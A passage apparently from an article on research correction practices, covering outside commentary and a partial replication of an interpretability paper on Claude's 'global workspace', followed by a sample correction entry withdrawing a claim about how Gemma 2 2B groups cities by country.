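Anthropic instead invited outside researchers to comment on a paper about Claude by Gurnee and colleagues, and published their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Gurnee and colleagues claim that the model's middle layers contain a kind of working memory for concepts it could put into words. To find these concepts, they estimated the average effect, across many texts, of a small change in an activation on the words the model later produces.

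Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, received an advance draft and worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia to try to replicate the results on Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda reports that the core claims replicated. The experiments on multilingual concepts and spelling mistakes worked, and asking the model to keep a concept in mind worked moderately well. Changing what the model reported had a weak effect in the expected direction. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed.

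A test using two-step factual questions gave ambiguous results. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could first identify France and then Paris. If it does, replacing "France" in its activations should change the answer. But in Qwen, directly replacing "Paris" worked better throughout. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that the model represents pairs such as France and Paris in closely related ways.

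The replication is weakest on the experiments on intermediate steps, including arithmetic, which Nanda had described as some of the most compelling evidence in the original paper. Nanda suggests that experimenter error or Qwen's weaker abilities may explain the failures. Either is plausible, and a positive control in Qwen would help to decide. Anyone who cites the paper as "independently replicated" should say which experiments they mean.

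The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache objected in the first draft of their commentary that Gurnee and colleagues hadn't shown that concepts enter the proposed working memory in an all-or-nothing way. Anthropic's researchers then added an experiment with ambiguous inputs, which provided some evidence that they do. Dehaene and Naccache kept their objection in the published commentary and put their discussion of the new findings in italics, so readers can see what the critics asked for and what changed. However, Anthropic chose the commentators, so their commentary can't replace criticism from uninvited critics.

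### A sample entry

A useful entry states what a reader who has seen only the original claim can still believe. It should also name other work that relied on the claim, which a version history doesn't do. The Gemma city experiment provides enough information for a complete example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original claim | Gemma 2 2B organises its knowledge of cities by country. Six pairs of cities in the same country had an average similarity of 0.921 within single attribution graphs. |
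| Control | Compare attribution graphs from different prompts, which removes the similarity that comes from sharing a graph. Drop the claim if the average is below 0.1. |
| Change from the plan | The decision rule referred to cities in the same country. The test compared each city with itself. |
| Result | The average similarity was 0.019, compared with 0.029 for cities in different countries and different graphs. |
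| Verdict | The author withdraws the claim. It is not established that the model organises cities by country. |
| What remains | The figure of 0.921 correctly describes similarity within single graphs. The model may represent countries in a way that this measure can't detect. |
| Affected later claims | The author's article of 17 March 2026 presented the country grouping as a working hypothesis and needs a correction. |
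| Date and version | Decision rule: 18 March 2026. Result: 8 April 2026. Software: circuit-tracer 0.3.1. The exact version of the project code that produced the 14 graphs is unknown. |
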